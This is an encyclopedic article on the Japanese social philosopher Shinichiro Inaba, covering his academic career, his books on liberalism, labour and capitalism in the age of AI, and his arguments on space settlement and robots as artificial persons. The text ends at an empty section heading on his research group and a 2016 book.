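# Shinichiro Inaba: career, books and the path to writing on AI and robots

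## Education, academic posts and fields of work

Shinichiro Inaba (稲葉振一郎, born 1963) is a Japanese social philosopher and a professor in the Faculty of Sociology at Meiji Gakuin University, a private university in Tokyo. He has written on economic thought, liberalism, inequality, sociology and ethics, mostly in Japanese and often for general readers. He came to artificial intelligence and robots both through the study of labour and capitalism and through the ethics of settling space. He also signs as Shin-ichiro Inaba, and KAKEN, the public database of Japanese research grants, lists his given name as Sinitirou, so a search under one spelling can miss part of his work.

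### Training and posts

Inaba was born in Tokyo and took his first degree at the Faculty of Sociology of Hitotsubashi University, a national university in Tokyo that specialises in the social sciences. He then did doctoral study in economics at the University of Tokyo, although he teaches in a sociology faculty and has published sociology textbooks. The publisher Kodansha names the Graduate School of Economics in its biography of him, which the National Diet Library reproduces in its record of his *AI時代の資本主義の哲学* (2022), a book on the philosophy of capitalism in the age of AI. Keiso Shobo also gives his graduate field as economics in the library's record of his *ナウシカ解読 増補版* (2019), as does Yuhikaku in the author's note to his ethics textbook *社会倫理学講義* (2021).

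He left Tokyo with the status *tan'i shutoku taigaku*, withdrawal after earning the credits. Students with this status have finished their doctoral coursework, and have often stayed for the full standard term, but leave without the degree because their dissertation has not yet passed. Chuo University's profile *YAJIMA Sohei*, on a scholar of ethics, gives the same status in English as "finished without a degree after completion of required course credits". In the humanities and social sciences of Inaba's generation, this was an ordinary way into a university post and was not seen as a failure.

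A doctorate can also come after a student leaves the doctoral course. The social psychologist Kazunori Inamasu left his course in March 2010 and received the degree in April 2013, according to his University of Tokyo curriculum vitae, *稲増 一憲 INAMASU, Kazunori*. Inaba's publishers' biographies of 2019, 2021 and 2022 all mention his withdrawal from the doctoral course but no doctorate. Japanese academics normally list a later doctorate, so he had probably not received one by 2022.

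His first posts were at Okayama University in western Japan, where he was a lecturer and then an associate professor of economics. He then moved to Meiji Gakuin as an associate professor and later became a professor. Yuhikaku's biography lists the posts in this order but gives no years. On 10 March 1994, Okayama's economics journal, *岡山大学経済学会雑誌* (1994), published the second part of a paper by Inaba on how Adam Smith and Hegel treated the problem of the poor. University journals like this mostly publish work by their own staff, so he was probably teaching at Okayama by then.

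Inaba must have moved to Tokyo before April 2007, because Yuhikaku lists his first position at Meiji Gakuin as *jokyōju*, a title that Japanese universities replaced with *junkyōju* that month. He was a full professor by 2010. KAKEN's *INABA Sinitirou 稲葉 振一郎* lists him at that rank in the Faculty of Sociology for 2010–2012, 2016–2022 and 2025. KAKEN takes a researcher's past affiliations from the grants he worked on, and Inaba was on none in the years between, so the gaps do not mean that he left. The 2025 entry covers the Japanese fiscal year that ended in March 2026, and the database still listed it as his current affiliation in June 2026.

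### From economics to social philosophy

Kodansha gives Inaba's speciality as social philosophy, the philosophical study of how societies are and should be organised. Keiso Shobo had earlier written "mainly social philosophy". Neither his graduate school nor his faculty is named after the field, but the label fits the questions he has worked on, which went beyond economics early on.

The 1994 paper comparing Smith and Hegel on the poor, for example, belongs equally to the history of economic thought and to the philosophy of how a society should treat its members. Smith was a moral philosopher as well as a founder of economics, and Hegel wrote in his political philosophy about the poverty that a market society produces alongside its wealth.

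Two years later Inaba published *ナウシカ解読* (*Deciphering Nausicaä*), which had little to do with economics. It is a study of *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*, Hayao Miyazaki's story of a princess in a poisoned future world. Inaba closely compared the long manga with the 1984 animated film to draw out Miyazaki's ethics and his ideas about utopia. The enlarged edition of 2019 adds supplementary essays and runs to 481 pages.

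The critic Masato Hase discusses the first edition of *Deciphering Nausicaä* in *アニメーションという思想* ("Animation as Thought"). He divides writing on Miyazaki into work that looks for a message and work that asks why the films succeed as entertainment, such as how they make a character's movements lively or a flight scene pleasurable. He places Inaba among the serious writers in the first group. In Hase's view, the book is reasonably good as philosophy and ethics but very odd as a book about manga and animation, because Inaba explains the difference between the manga and animated versions only through plot, dialogue and message. This is a strong criticism of a book about a visual medium. It also shows that a reader from film studies, with no stake in Inaba's academic label, already saw him as a philosopher.

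Inaba then wrote books on liberalism, economics, capital and the public sphere, as well as a 2009 introduction to sociology that grew out of his lectures. Cataloguers have classed his books under several subjects. For example, the National Diet Library places *Deciphering Nausicaä* under animated film and his 2022 book under capitalism.

His grants also lie outside economics. Between 2010 and 2012 he was a member of a project led by Teruyuki Hirota at Nihon University, under a Grant-in-Aid for Scientific Research (B) in the sociology of education. *稲葉 振一郎 INABA Sinitirou*, the Japanese version of his entry in the KAKEN database, gives a project title that translates roughly as research on the theoretical and practical consistency between theories and visions of society and the design of education systems. The official English title uses the less clear "integrity" for "consistency". The project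 took up a question from social philosophy, whether the schools people propose actually fit their view of a good society. Other members included Akio Miyadera, Shigeo Kodama and Norihiro Nihei. KAKEN credits one publication by Inaba to the project, a 2011 article in the online journal *Synodos* that looks indirectly at "postmodern" education studies in Japan. He was later a member of two projects on space, and he led none of the three.

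Inaba attaches little importance to disciplinary names. In the preface to *社会倫理学講義* (*Lectures on Social Ethics*), he tells readers not to worry about the word "social". The book grew out of a course that was called social ethics because a sociology department offered it. When he was an undergraduate, nearly forty years earlier, Hitotsubashi's sociology faculty taught courses called "social ethics" and "social philosophy". He notes that both still exist, and doubts there was any deeper reason for their names either. As a slightly better justification, he says he wrote the book for social science students who will go into business or public service, and who need an introduction to ethics and philosophy while they study social problems and policy.

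### Applied ethics and moral status

Applied ethics deals with moral questions in practical fields such as medicine, the environment or technology. Normative ethics concerns general standards of right and wrong, and metaethics concerns what moral judgements are and whether they can be true. Inaba's textbook covers all three. In its preface, he writes that until the 1980s, ethics at Japanese universities meant reading the texts of established great thinkers. Lecturers treated even Heidegger, who lived until 1976, as a classic. From the second half of the 1980s, the subject turned sharply towards the present, influenced by applied ethics from the English-speaking world and postmodern thought from France. Inaba was an undergraduate at about the end of the older period.

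Four of the textbook's fourteen lectures are on applied ethics, with one each on medicine, the environment, animals and AI. The problem of moral status recurs in all four. A being has moral status if others must take its interests or rights into account for its own sake. Smashing someone's bicycle wrongs the owner, not the bicycle, but most people think that cruelty to a dog wrongs the dog, whoever owns it.

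In the lecture on medicine, Inaba discusses the problem as it arises in abortion and the definition of death. He examines "person theory", a family of views on which full moral status depends on being a person, usually understood as having capacities such as self-awareness, rather than just on belonging to the human species. He returns to it in the lecture on the environment, where he asks whether people who do not yet exist can have rights against the living. For animals, he asks whether the morally important feature of a mind is the capacity to act or to feel pleasure and pain, and he addresses the difficulty that nobody can observe another creature's sensations. The lecture on AI begins with machine learning and the replacement of labour, then covers the reasons for making artificial humans and the rights they might have. The final lecture returns to what moral status means.

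Inaba lays the groundwork for this in the opening lecture, where he explains why ethics belongs to philosophy and not to science. He starts from the distinction, usually traced to David Hume, between what is and what ought to be. Many people hurt others, but it does not follow that anyone may. He grants that moral codes vary with time, place and technology, and that an outside observer can study this variation as a matter of fact. For people within a society, however, moral rules are already in place before they act, and when they break a rule, they do not normally conclude that the rule was wrong. Inaba compares morality in this respect to logic, mathematics and the rules of a language. He calls it "transcendental", a term from Kant's tradition for what comes before particular experiences and makes them possible.

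His main illustration is a thought experiment about life on other worlds:

- Biologists learn what living things have in common by studying them, but they must first have picked out some things as probably alive.
- Life found elsewhere might well run on chemical reactions in water and proteins, as ours does. It would be very unlikely to have the same DNA.
- DNA therefore cannot be the test by which the discoverers would call the thing alive. They would have to work out a new criterion on the spot, and only then would they learn how far it agreed with the old one.
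- Both criteria would still count as definitions of life, so something must make them definitions of the same thing. Inaba calls this "the definition of the definition of life", and he locates it at the transcendental level.

He then applies the argument to the concept "human". Meeting intelligent aliens would force people to revise it too, and the revision would matter morally because humans are the standard example both of those who owe moral consideration and of those who are owed it.

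A biologist could challenge the last step of the argument about life by replying that metabolism, reproduction and evolution are already broader criteria than DNA, that scientists arrived at them through experience, and that extending them to a new case would be ordinary science. Inaba partly allows for this, since he claims only that basic concepts are transcendental to some degree. His point about "human" is stronger, because it concerns whom to treat as an equal, and a list of an alien's biological properties would not settle that question.

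### Principal books

Yuhikaku's biography of Inaba lists every title in the table up to 2019 except the Kodansha book on capitalism and the ethics textbook, which appear in publisher's or library records. The English titles are explanatory translations.

| Year | Title | English gloss | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | ナウシカ解読 | Deciphering Nausicaä | Madosha |
| 1999 | リベラリズムの存在証明 | Proof of the Existence of Liberalism | Kinokuniya Shoten |
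| 2004 | 経済学という教養 | Economics as General Education | Toyo Keizai |
| 2005 | 「資本」論 | On "Capital" | Chikuma Shobo |
| 2008 | 「公共性」論 | On "Publicness" | NTT Publishing |
| 2009 | 社会学入門 | Introduction to Sociology | NHK Publishing |
| 2016 | 不平等との闘い | The Fight against Inequality | Bungeishunju |
| 2016 | 宇宙倫理学入門 | Introduction to Space Ethics | Nakanishiya |
| 2017 | 政治の理論 | A Theory of Politics | Chuokoron-Shinsha |
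| 2018 | 「新自由主義」の妖怪 | The Spectre of "Neoliberalism" | Aki Shobo |
| 2019 | AI時代の労働の哲学 | The Philosophy of Labour in the Age of AI | Kodansha |
| 2019 | 銀河帝国は必要か? | Do We Need a Galactic Empire? | Chikuma Shobo |
| 2019 | ナウシカ解読 増補版 | Deciphering Nausicaä, enlarged edition | Keiso Shobo |
| 2021 | 社会倫理学講義 | Lectures on Social Ethics | Yuhikaku |
| 2022 | AI時代の資本主義の哲学 | The Philosophy of Capitalism in the Age of AI | Kodansha |

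## Economics, liberalism, labour and capitalism

Inaba had been writing books on liberalism, inequality and capital for twenty years when he published one on AI and work in 2019. That book starts from the question of what labour is, and its 2022 successor is about what capitalism is. Both continue his earlier social and economic writing.

### Liberalism, inequality and the market

After *Proof of the Existence of Liberalism* (1999), Inaba wrote *Economics as General Education*, which Chikuma Shobo reissued in 2008 as an enlarged paperback, according to the author's note in *社会倫理学講義* (*Lectures on Social Ethics*).

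In 2005 Inaba published *On "Capital"*, with a subtitle that translates roughly as "bodies that trade, bodies that are traded". The phrase fits wage workers, who can't hand over what they sell and leave, as a shopkeeper selling a chair can, because their ability to work is inseparable from their bodies. A worker is both the seller and, until the shift ends, part of what the employer is paying for. Inaba returned to the distinction between persons and things in his 2019 book on AI and labour.

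*The Fight against Inequality* (2016) covers thinkers "from Rousseau to Piketty", according to its subtitle. Jean-Jacques Rousseau traced inequality to the invention of private property in his discourse of 1755. The economist Thomas Piketty measured it with tax records, and argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate when the return on capital stays above the economy's growth rate. *A Theory of Politics* (2017) is subtitled "for a liberal republicanism". Liberals have usually understood freedom as the absence of interference, but many republicans consider a servant with a kind master unfree because the master could interfere at any time. *The Spectre of "Neoliberalism"* (2018) is, by its subtitle, an essay in the history of capitalism.

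### Lectures on Social Ethics

In the preface to his 2021 textbook, Inaba says that it takes up the themes of several of his earlier books in a new order. He had planned to teach the course from an existing textbook, but circumstances forced him to prepare his own material. His 2009 introduction to sociology contained only what he wanted to write, whereas he organised the 2021 book mainly around what a textbook has to cover. He admits he is less sure that it is fun to read on its own.

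Three of its fourteen lectures set out the main theories of right and wrong. The first covers utilitarianism, the view that the right act or policy is the one that produces the most happiness. Inaba traces it from Jeremy Bentham to modern economics, with a section on whether anyone can compare one person's utility with another's.

Much economic policy depends on whether one person's gain in happiness can be compared with another's loss. Suppose a government takes 10,000 yen from a millionaire and gives it to a student who cannot afford food. Bentham would approve if the student gained more happiness than the millionaire lost. From the 1930s onwards, many economists replied that there is no scientific way to make this comparison, and approved only changes that leave nobody worse off. The transfer fails that test however hungry the student is, because the millionaire loses money.

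Inaba also separates utilitarianism from two broader ideas it contains, consequentialism and welfarism. Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Welfarists hold that the only results that matter are individuals' welfare, or how well their lives go. Utilitarians accept both ideas and add up the welfare, so someone can reject the adding-up and still accept the other two ideas.

The lecture on rights begins with Immanuel Kant and moves to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents or beliefs, a situation he called the original position. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties and would allow economic inequalities only if they benefited the worst off. One common doubt is that real people know their beliefs and attachments, so it is unclear why a choice made without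 that knowledge should bind them. Inaba discusses doubts about the original position before asking why anyone should be a liberal and which freedoms deserve respect.

Virtue ethics, the third theory, starts from the character of the person who acts. Inaba presents its revival as a return to an older orthodoxy, and devotes one section to its latent discrimination. Aristotle, the tradition's main source, believed that some people were slaves by nature. A liberal society rests on people having equal standing, so anyone who ranks characters as better or worse has to explain why this does not also rank the people.

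The next three lectures are on metaethics. Inaba has already said in the opening lecture that people normally expect a moral judgement to hold regardless of who acts or in what circumstances. This is a problem for emotivism, the theory that "stealing is wrong" expresses the speaker's disapproval rather than stating a fact, because a thief who feels no disapproval could dismiss the judgement. Inaba then examines several forms of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. One treats morality as a human artefact whose values have functions, as tools do, and he discusses the scope of this idea and his reservations about it. He also considers error theory, which holds that moral statements try to state facts but are all false, and the proposal that morality resembles a game of make-believe.

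His older political interests are easiest to see in the ninth lecture, which covers the public and the private, the quarrel between liberals and Marxists, global justice and modern war. He asks what the normative ethics of Marxism is, which is a puzzle because Marx denounced exploitation but had little patience with socialists who appealed to justice. He returns to economics in the lecture on the environment, which opens with pollution as a market failure. A factory's owner keeps the profit while the neighbours breathe the smoke, so the market price of the goods leaves out part of their cost.

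### What labour is

*AI時代の労働の哲学* (*The Philosophy of Labour in the Age of AI*) appeared in September 2019. According to the summary in the National Diet Library's catalogue, the fear that AI will take people's jobs is an example of the "old and new problem" of technology taking jobs. Inaba returns to the concept of labour to examine whether AI will have the same impact as earlier mechanisation. The chapter headings show the order of the discussion in detail but seldom indicate his conclusions.

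He opens with Adam Smith, Hegel, Marx and John Locke, whose accounts of labour differ a good deal:

- Smith explained the wealth of nations by the division of labour, but also thought that a life spent on a few simple operations would dull a worker's mind.
- Hegel observed that dividing up work makes it more and more mechanical, until a machine can take the worker's place.
- Locke derived property from labour. People own their bodies and their work, so they come to own the unowned things they work on.
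- Marx held that under capitalism workers lose control of what they make, and that their own activity becomes alien to them.

Three sections are about Marx, covering alienated labour, the several layers of alienation, and production and communication. In his manuscripts of 1844, Marx wrote that workers are alienated from the product, the activity of working, their nature as human beings and one another. Jürgen Habermas's well-known criticism on the last topic is that Marx tried to explain too much of social life by production and neglected how people reach an understanding by talking.

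AI could affect each of these layers differently. Software that takes over the dull part of a job might make the activity less alienating, while the worker still has no say over the product. If it takes over the skilled part and leaves the worker to watch a screen, the activity gets worse even if the wage stays the same.

In the second chapter, Inaba compares employment with two other legal forms of working for someone else. Japan's Civil Code has separate rules for each of the three. In *koyō*, or employment, a worker follows the employer's direction and receives a wage. In *ukeoi*, a contractor promises a finished result, such as a house, and earns the fee by completing it. In *inin*, or mandate, someone such as a lawyer is entrusted with another person's affairs. They owe the client care and use their own judgement, but do not normally guarantee success.

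These contracts divide risk differently, and Inaba has a section on risk and labour. An employee who works all month is owed the wage even if the goods do not sell. A builder whose house takes twice as long as planned usually bears the extra cost. Inaba also discusses the labour of the capitalist. Many owners also manage, which complicates any theory that separates work from ownership.

A machine cannot be a party to any of these contracts. Its owner uses it or rents it out, and nobody owes it a wage. So when a firm replaces an employee with software, it gives up a relationship with a person and instead owns or rents a thing, even if the task stays the same.

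### Machines and jobs

Inaba comes to AI only in the third chapter, after a section headed "Before AI". He surveys the AI boom and changes at the production site, then places both in economists' long debate about machines. David Ricardo's change of mind is the classic episode in that debate. He had believed machinery benefited all classes, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* conceding that it could harm workers.

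The more optimistic view is that workers replaced by machines can find other work. Suppose a machine lets fifty packers do the work of a hundred. Packing becomes cheaper, so customers either buy more packed goods or have money left for other things, and firms need people to supply what they buy. If wages adjust and workers can move freely, the fifty who lost their jobs find new ones, though perhaps at lower pay. Unemployment lasts only if something keeps them from the new jobs, which may, for example, be in another city or need skills that a fifty-year-old packer does not have. Inaba devotes a section to these labour market imperfections.

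He then distinguishes physical capital from human capital, the skill and knowledge that make a worker more productive. A firm can buy and sell machines, but it cannot own an employee's training, which leaves with the employee. Technology can move value from one kind of capital to the other. When a program does what a trained clerk used to do, part of the return on the clerk's training may go to the program's owner.

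The chapter ends with skill-biased technical change, which is technology that raises demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. It became a leading explanation for the widening pay gap between American graduates and other workers from the 1980s, when computers spread through offices. On this account, new machines do harm mainly by widening the wage gap, and they need not cause mass unemployment. The topic also connects the book to Inaba's earlier work on inequality.

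The book's date also matters most here. In 2019 the AI boom meant statistical machine learning, in which programs find patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules written by hand. OpenAI released ChatGPT three years later, and language models now write software and carry out long tasks that used to require trained professionals. If such systems replace more skilled work than they assist, the bias towards skill could weaken or reverse. The rest of the economic reasoning applies whichever workers the machine replaces, since both packers and programmers who lose their jobs still need new ones that they can reach and do.

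### Between persons and things

Inaba's fourth chapter goes beyond jobs and returns to alienation, now with machines and AI, then moves through bureaucracy to fetishism and reification. Marx used "fetishism" for the way relations between people in a market look like properties of things. A coat's price seems to belong to it just as its weight does, though the price depends on what many people do. Reification is the wider process by which human relations take on the form of things.

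Marxists have mostly treated reification as an evil. Inaba's section title "Is reification really so bad?" suggests at least some sympathy for the opposing view. There is a good case for that view. Georg Simmel argued in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900) that money frees people from personal dependence. A tenant who pays rent in money, for example, does not have to please the landlord as a serf had to please a lord. The drawback is that no particular person is responsible for the result, and the impersonality of the procedure may be little comfort to a worker who is dismissed.

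The last two sections of the chapter cover how new AI is and whether it is becoming "human". The fifth chapter, "So what is the problem?", opens with the breakdown of the division between persons and things. Modern law relies heavily on this division, under which persons hold rights, make contracts and own things. Slavery classed human beings as things, and abolition was supposed to end that for everyone.

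Animals already fit the division badly. In Japan a dog is legally a thing that people may buy and sell, yet the law punishes an owner who abuses it. Inaba discusses humans and animals, and humans as animals, then ends the chapter with a section called "Between humans and animals, and AI". So the book allows that AI could be something between a tool and a worker. Inaba takes up the separate question of robots' moral status in his work on space and robots.

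The chapter also has sections on virtue and status and on AI and the status system. In a status society, a person's rights and duties depend on their rank, such as lord, servant or slave. Modern societies replaced these ranks, at least formally, with equal legal persons. A machine that could do most of what a servant does, but could still be sold by its owner, would have a rank much like the ones they abolished. Its owner might also return to old habits of command. This worry is similar to the one about virtue ethics in the textbook, that differences in ability or character threaten equal standing.

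The Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with sensors and network connections, and "second nature" come between these discussions. Philosophers since Hegel have used "second nature" for customs and institutions that people made but live in as if they were natural. In the textbook's AI lecture, Inaba follows a similar sequence, moving from "real robots" to robots within an artificial ecosystem, and only then to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. When people are dealing with a whole environment of connected devices, asking whether one particular machine is a tool or a worker may miss the point.

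The same lecture, published in March 2021, treats the risks of machine learning as a problem of trial and error inside a black box. A system can learn to give good answers without anyone being able to explain how it reaches them. Inaba then discusses understanding and experience in how people live with technology. People have long relied on things they did not understand, such as medicines that worked before anyone knew why. But experience is a weaker guide when conditions change, because past success does not show which conditions it depended on.

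KAKEN lists both the labour book and the textbook under a grant for research on the social impact of space science and technology, which Makoto Kureha led from 2018 to 2022, although neither book is mainly about space. Inaba was evidently working on labour, ethics and space settlement at the same time.

### What capitalism is

The labour book closes with an epilogue on AI and capitalism. Inaba starts with what AI means for the choice between capitalism and socialism, then asks what "capitalism" is, and finishes with globalisation, the revolution in information technology, and AI and capital. The first topic is part of an old debate. Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1930s and 1940s that central planners could never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, which prices bring together. People have repeatedly asked whether this is still true as computers have improved.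 Processing power addresses only part of Hayek's objection, because much of this knowledge exists only in the heads of the people directly involved, and some of it appears only when they have to make a choice.

In May 2022 Inaba published *AI時代の資本主義の哲学* (*The Philosophy of Capitalism in the Age of AI*), a book on how to define capitalism. According to the library's summary, it uses both history and concepts to try to grasp the essence of capitalism in a period of great change and to update its definition. The summary does not give the new definition or mention AI outside the title.

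How AI could affect capitalism depends on how capitalism is defined. If it means that most people live by selling their labour, machines that did nearly all the work would end it. If it means private ownership of the means of production, it could survive, with more of the income going to the machines' owners. If it means markets and competition, the outcome would depend on whether many firms owned the machines or only a few.

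The book came out six months before ChatGPT, so neither of Inaba's two books on the age of AI is a response to generative AI. His next large collection, *宇宙・動物・資本主義* (*Space, Animals, Capitalism*, 2024), contains 604 pages of his dialogues with other writers. Inaba titled the preface "Affirming a pitch-dark future that no one has ever walked". The first part, on changing images of human beings and society, contains conversations with the legal philosopher Takehiro Ohya, the critic Hiromitsu Yoshikawa and the sociologist Masahiko Kishi. Their titles refer to the image of society in the new century, the future of "the human" and how far sociology will go, and none mentions generative AI.

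## From space settlement to robots as persons

Inaba set out his argument from space to robots in a long paper for a Meiji Gakuin journal, *宇宙倫理・ロボット倫理・ヒューマン・エンハンスメント倫理の交差点* ("The intersection of space ethics, robot ethics and human enhancement ethics", 2014). Space ethics is the part of applied ethics that deals with exploring, using and settling space. Human enhancement is the use of technology to give people abilities beyond normal health. The paper grew out of two talks to a bioethics study group in Kyoto in September and December 2013.

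He described how he came to these subjects in *宇宙倫理学研究会*, a report that Makoto Kureha, Tetsuji Iseda and colleagues wrote in late 2015 for JAXA, the Japanese space agency. He had been studying imagination in science fiction in *Deciphering Nausicaä* and a 2005 book on the manga artist Yuichi Hasegawa, and moved from there to the ethics of settling space. He brought in robots when he asked what kind of society would want to settle it. But his interest in robots was older, since the 2014 paper cites the 2005 book for a comparison between robots and indentured servants. The step from space to robots therefore follows his argument more than the order in which he discovered the subjects.

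### Science fiction as a method

Inaba begins the 2014 paper by asking why science is bad at predicting the future. A typical scientific model has a fixed set of variables, and the modeller calculates how they will change from a given starting point. But in living things and societies, new factors appear over time. Someone forecasting the music trade in 1960 could have projected record sales, but would have had no variable for file sharing. A modeller can add a hidden variable that controls when new ones appear, but Inaba calls this rigging the game, because it works only for someone who already knows what happened.

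Inaba therefore gives up on predicting the path and tries to map a "space of possibilities", meaning the factors that could matter and roughly where they could lead. A science fiction writer picks one interesting point in that space and describes it vividly enough for readers to imagine living there. Inaba thinks reading such stories as forecasts is mostly pointless. A good story can still suggest the other possibilities around it, though scientific inquiry is better at examining them. He takes ideas from the fiction and tries to argue like a scientist.

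Inaba noticed that science fiction writers who took current physics and astronomy seriously had mostly stopped writing about people like us travelling to the stars. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), humanity consists of biological people, robots with software minds, and "citizens" who are pure software. The citizens explore space by launching a thousand copies of their whole computer world, and wake up only when a ship reaches something interesting. Such beings are posthumans, descendants or successors of humanity who differ greatly from us.

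In *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction*, Inaba (2023) again treated the genre as a possible source of ideas for space ethics. Fashions in fiction are weak evidence about the future, so his case depends on the economics and physics he adds.

### Why few people would settle in space

In the 2014 paper, Inaba asks whether large numbers of people would ever live permanently beyond Earth. He leaves aside the practical problems of satellites and space debris and, at first, the possibility of meeting aliens. In the 1970s, the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed huge artificial habitats near Earth because he assumed that population would soon outgrow the planet. Inaba replies that population growth has slowed sharply and that the total should level off in this century or the next. Better mining and more efficient use have also delayed the exhaustion of minerals.

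Space might still attract people by offering new wealth, such as the metals and water in asteroids. For most of history, new land and higher output led to more births. But once a society has moved from high birth and death rates to low ones, it tends to put its gains into living standards and education. Inaba expects the same of wealth from space. So settlement would depend mainly on how many people wanted a separate community enough to pay for it and give up the conveniences of Earth.

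Lifting goods out of Earth's gravity is expensive, so a space colony would have to be nearly self-sufficient. A habitat built in open space could grow food but would have no ore. Inaba thinks a hollowed-out asteroid is more realistic, because the rock would provide both ore and a shield against radiation. But the ore would probably run out within a few decades to a few centuries, and the residents would then have to move unless they had found something else to export.

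They would also have to choose where to keep the asteroid. If they towed it near the Moon, at enormous cost, they could still talk to people on Earth with a delay of seconds. Leaving it in its own orbit would be far cheaper, but messages would take minutes or longer. In the JAXA report, Inaba compares this to going back to the time before the telephone, when people relied on letters. He adds that it would reverse a very long trend, since the rise of cities and states has mostly brought scattered groups together.

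Over hundreds or thousands of years, isolated colonists might also diverge biologically. They might find it easier to alter their bodies than to copy Earth's air, water and microbes. Inaba takes the extreme case from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who imagined people adapted to live in a vacuum. Such people could not have children with people from Earth, eat the same food as them or meet them without one side wearing a spacesuit. Inaba grants that colonists might hardly change if they controlled their artificial surroundings carefully enough, but he doubts that anyone would pay for this on a large scale. He provisionally advises people who want to keep their present biological nature to use space only for research and resources.

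### From interstellar probes to autonomous robots

Travel to other stars makes the difficulty much worse. In the 2014 paper, Inaba assumes that a crewed ship could reach a few per cent of the speed of light. The crew would need supplies for centuries and fuel to slow down on arrival, with more fuel if they meant to return. Unless people could hibernate safely or live about ten times as long, several generations would be born and die on board. The ship would be a colony that could neither turn back nor call for help, and its people would have to keep to one purpose for the whole voyage.

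An uncrewed probe avoids most of this. It carries no food, air or heavy shielding and does not need to return, so engineers can make it very small. Inaba thinks a catapult-like launcher at home could even bring it close to the speed of light. The remaining problem is communication.

A probe travelling at 5% of the speed of light would need 200 years to reach a star ten light years away. A question sent from there would take ten years to reach Earth, and the answer would take another ten to return. A faster probe would shorten the journey but not the 20-year wait.

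This would not matter for much of the work, since astronomers could learn a good deal about the planets beforehand and engineers could program the probe to enter orbit. Inaba is more concerned about meeting intelligent life. Observers on Earth might detect a civilisation that used radio, but they could hardly tell whether a planet had a society at the level of Europe before the industrial revolution. A probe could discover one from orbit and keep its distance for decades while people on Earth decided what to do. Once it had landed and made contact, however, somebody or something there would have to decide. Inaba concludes that the best preparation would be an autonomous robot with roughly human intelligence, which could judge and act without instructions.

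He limits this conclusion. Searches had already made it very unlikely that any civilisation using radio existed within a few dozen light years. If a mission's planners expect to meet nobody they could communicate with, an ordinary probe is enough, and its findings about stars and planets would justify sending it. In slides for *宇宙倫理学の試み* ("An Attempt at Space Ethics"), a lecture at Kochi University of Technology on 15 May 2015, he narrowed the case further, saying that a visit in search of intelligent life would make sense only if observers on Earth had first found a strong candidate.

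### Why make artificial persons?

In the 2014 paper, Inaba then sets the space mission aside for a while and considers what it would mean to have such robots at all. He leaves open whether anyone can build them. He proposes that if people cannot help treating a machine as human, they may count it as about as intelligent and free as a human. He calls biological humans "natural persons" and manufactured ones "artificial persons". A company is also a legal person, but it can act only through human beings, whereas an artificial person would act for itself. This leaves the question of why anyone would make artificial persons when there are already billions of natural ones.

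Many roboticists see no point in building humanlike robots. In a 2015 lecture, Inaba illustrates this view with an introductory book by Shigeo Hirose, an engineer known for his snake-like robots. The argument is that humans are the most efficient at what humans can do, so robots are useful for jobs that human bodies do badly or cannot do, and their shape should suit the job.

Inaba adds his own argument to the objection. He holds that a mind like ours can develop only in a society, through dealings with many others. A robot would therefore have to live among people, in a body they could get along with. Putting a humanlike mind into a machine shaped for the sea floor would create a lonely monster. He says it is reasonable to keep working robots mindless, or at most as intelligent as the higher animals, in which case humanlike robots would be luxuries.

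Inaba responds by looking for a job that would need a robot that is a person. The job would have to be too far away for remote control, require faster reactions than human nerves allow even in a modified body, and be too unpredictable for a fixed program. Work in deep space fits, especially a search for intelligent life around another star.

Inaba uses *PLUTO*, Naoki Urasawa's reworking of a story from Osamu Tezuka's manga *Astro Boy*, to answer the problem of the body. Its giant combat robots have second, human-looking bodies for everyday life. If a mind can move between bodies, the same robot can do work unsuited to a human body and still live among people. In the lecture, Inaba also jokes that crewed spaceflight may end up as an impractical luxury too, because it costs a lot, endangers the crew and brings back little that machines could not.

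This answers Hirose on usefulness, but it raises a moral problem that Inaba takes more seriously. A robot with a humanlike mind would have rights, so nobody could force it to go on a mission with no return. Some humans would volunteer for one, but a robot built for the mission would never have had another life to choose. Inaba admits it is paradoxical to worry more about the robot than about the human, and explains that the robot, like a child, is in the care of those who made it. In the 2014 paper, he leaves open whether limits on such a robot's rights are always wrong or are acceptable with due compensation, which would count towards the cost of the mission. Either way, the robot would have to give informed consent. So there may be a job for an artificial person, but Inaba doubts that the job alone could justify making one.

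### Robots as children

Ordinary sales raise a similar difficulty. If a customer buys and owns a robot that is a person, that is slavery. If the manufacturer frees each robot as it leaves the factory, nobody pays for it. The difficulty hardly matters for a few prototypes, whose developers would look after them much as parents do, but it does matter once factories can mass-produce such robots.

The only basic way out Inaba sees is for people to want robots as they want children. People have children for support in old age, to carry on a family or its business, or simply to love them. Parents may hope that a daughter will take over the shop, but they are not allowed to force her. People still have children on these terms, though fewer than before. He suggests that humans could likewise take charge of a robot person for a limited time, on condition that they later set it free.

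Under the arrangement described in an appendix to the paper, the owner could require a robot to work until the investment had paid for itself. If the robot then wanted to be free and was capable of it, the owner would give up ownership, and any further work would need a new agreement, such as an employment contract.

Inaba's argument is weak in comparing the robot both to a child and to a servant bound by debt. Children do not have to work off the cost of their upbringing before they may leave home. Bonded servants do have to repay a debt, but some of them agreed to it, while the robot would owe the cost of its manufacture without having agreed to anything. A 1956 United Nations convention classes debt bondage as a practice similar to slavery. Inaba himself expects robots to suffer even worse abuse than human servants and children have, and says the arrangement could be stable only if the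 robots themselves demanded their rights.

He also doubts that there would be many robot persons, because people who want a child can have one or adopt. He predicts that most autonomous robots would be more like sheepdogs, able to act by themselves but not to sign on their owner's behalf or take the blame. He thinks these robots may be the harder case for ethics. A robot that is clearly a person should be treated as one, but "rights" and "duties" do not suit a robot that is like a sheepdog, so he suggests an ethics of care and training instead.

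If artificial persons did become common, they would need a way to support themselves. Inaba considers how they might do this using Egan's *Permutation City*, in which scanned copies of dead people run as software. Even the richest copies run at less than a tenth of human speed, so they cannot do useful work for living people and depend on their old investments. If they ran as fast as humans or faster, they could sell services, process information or operate robots in dangerous places. Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, because each gains by focusing on what it does relatively well. But Inaba ends the appendix by asking, without answering, what natural persons will still do relatively well once artificial persons outnumber and outperform them.

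### The research group and the 2016 book

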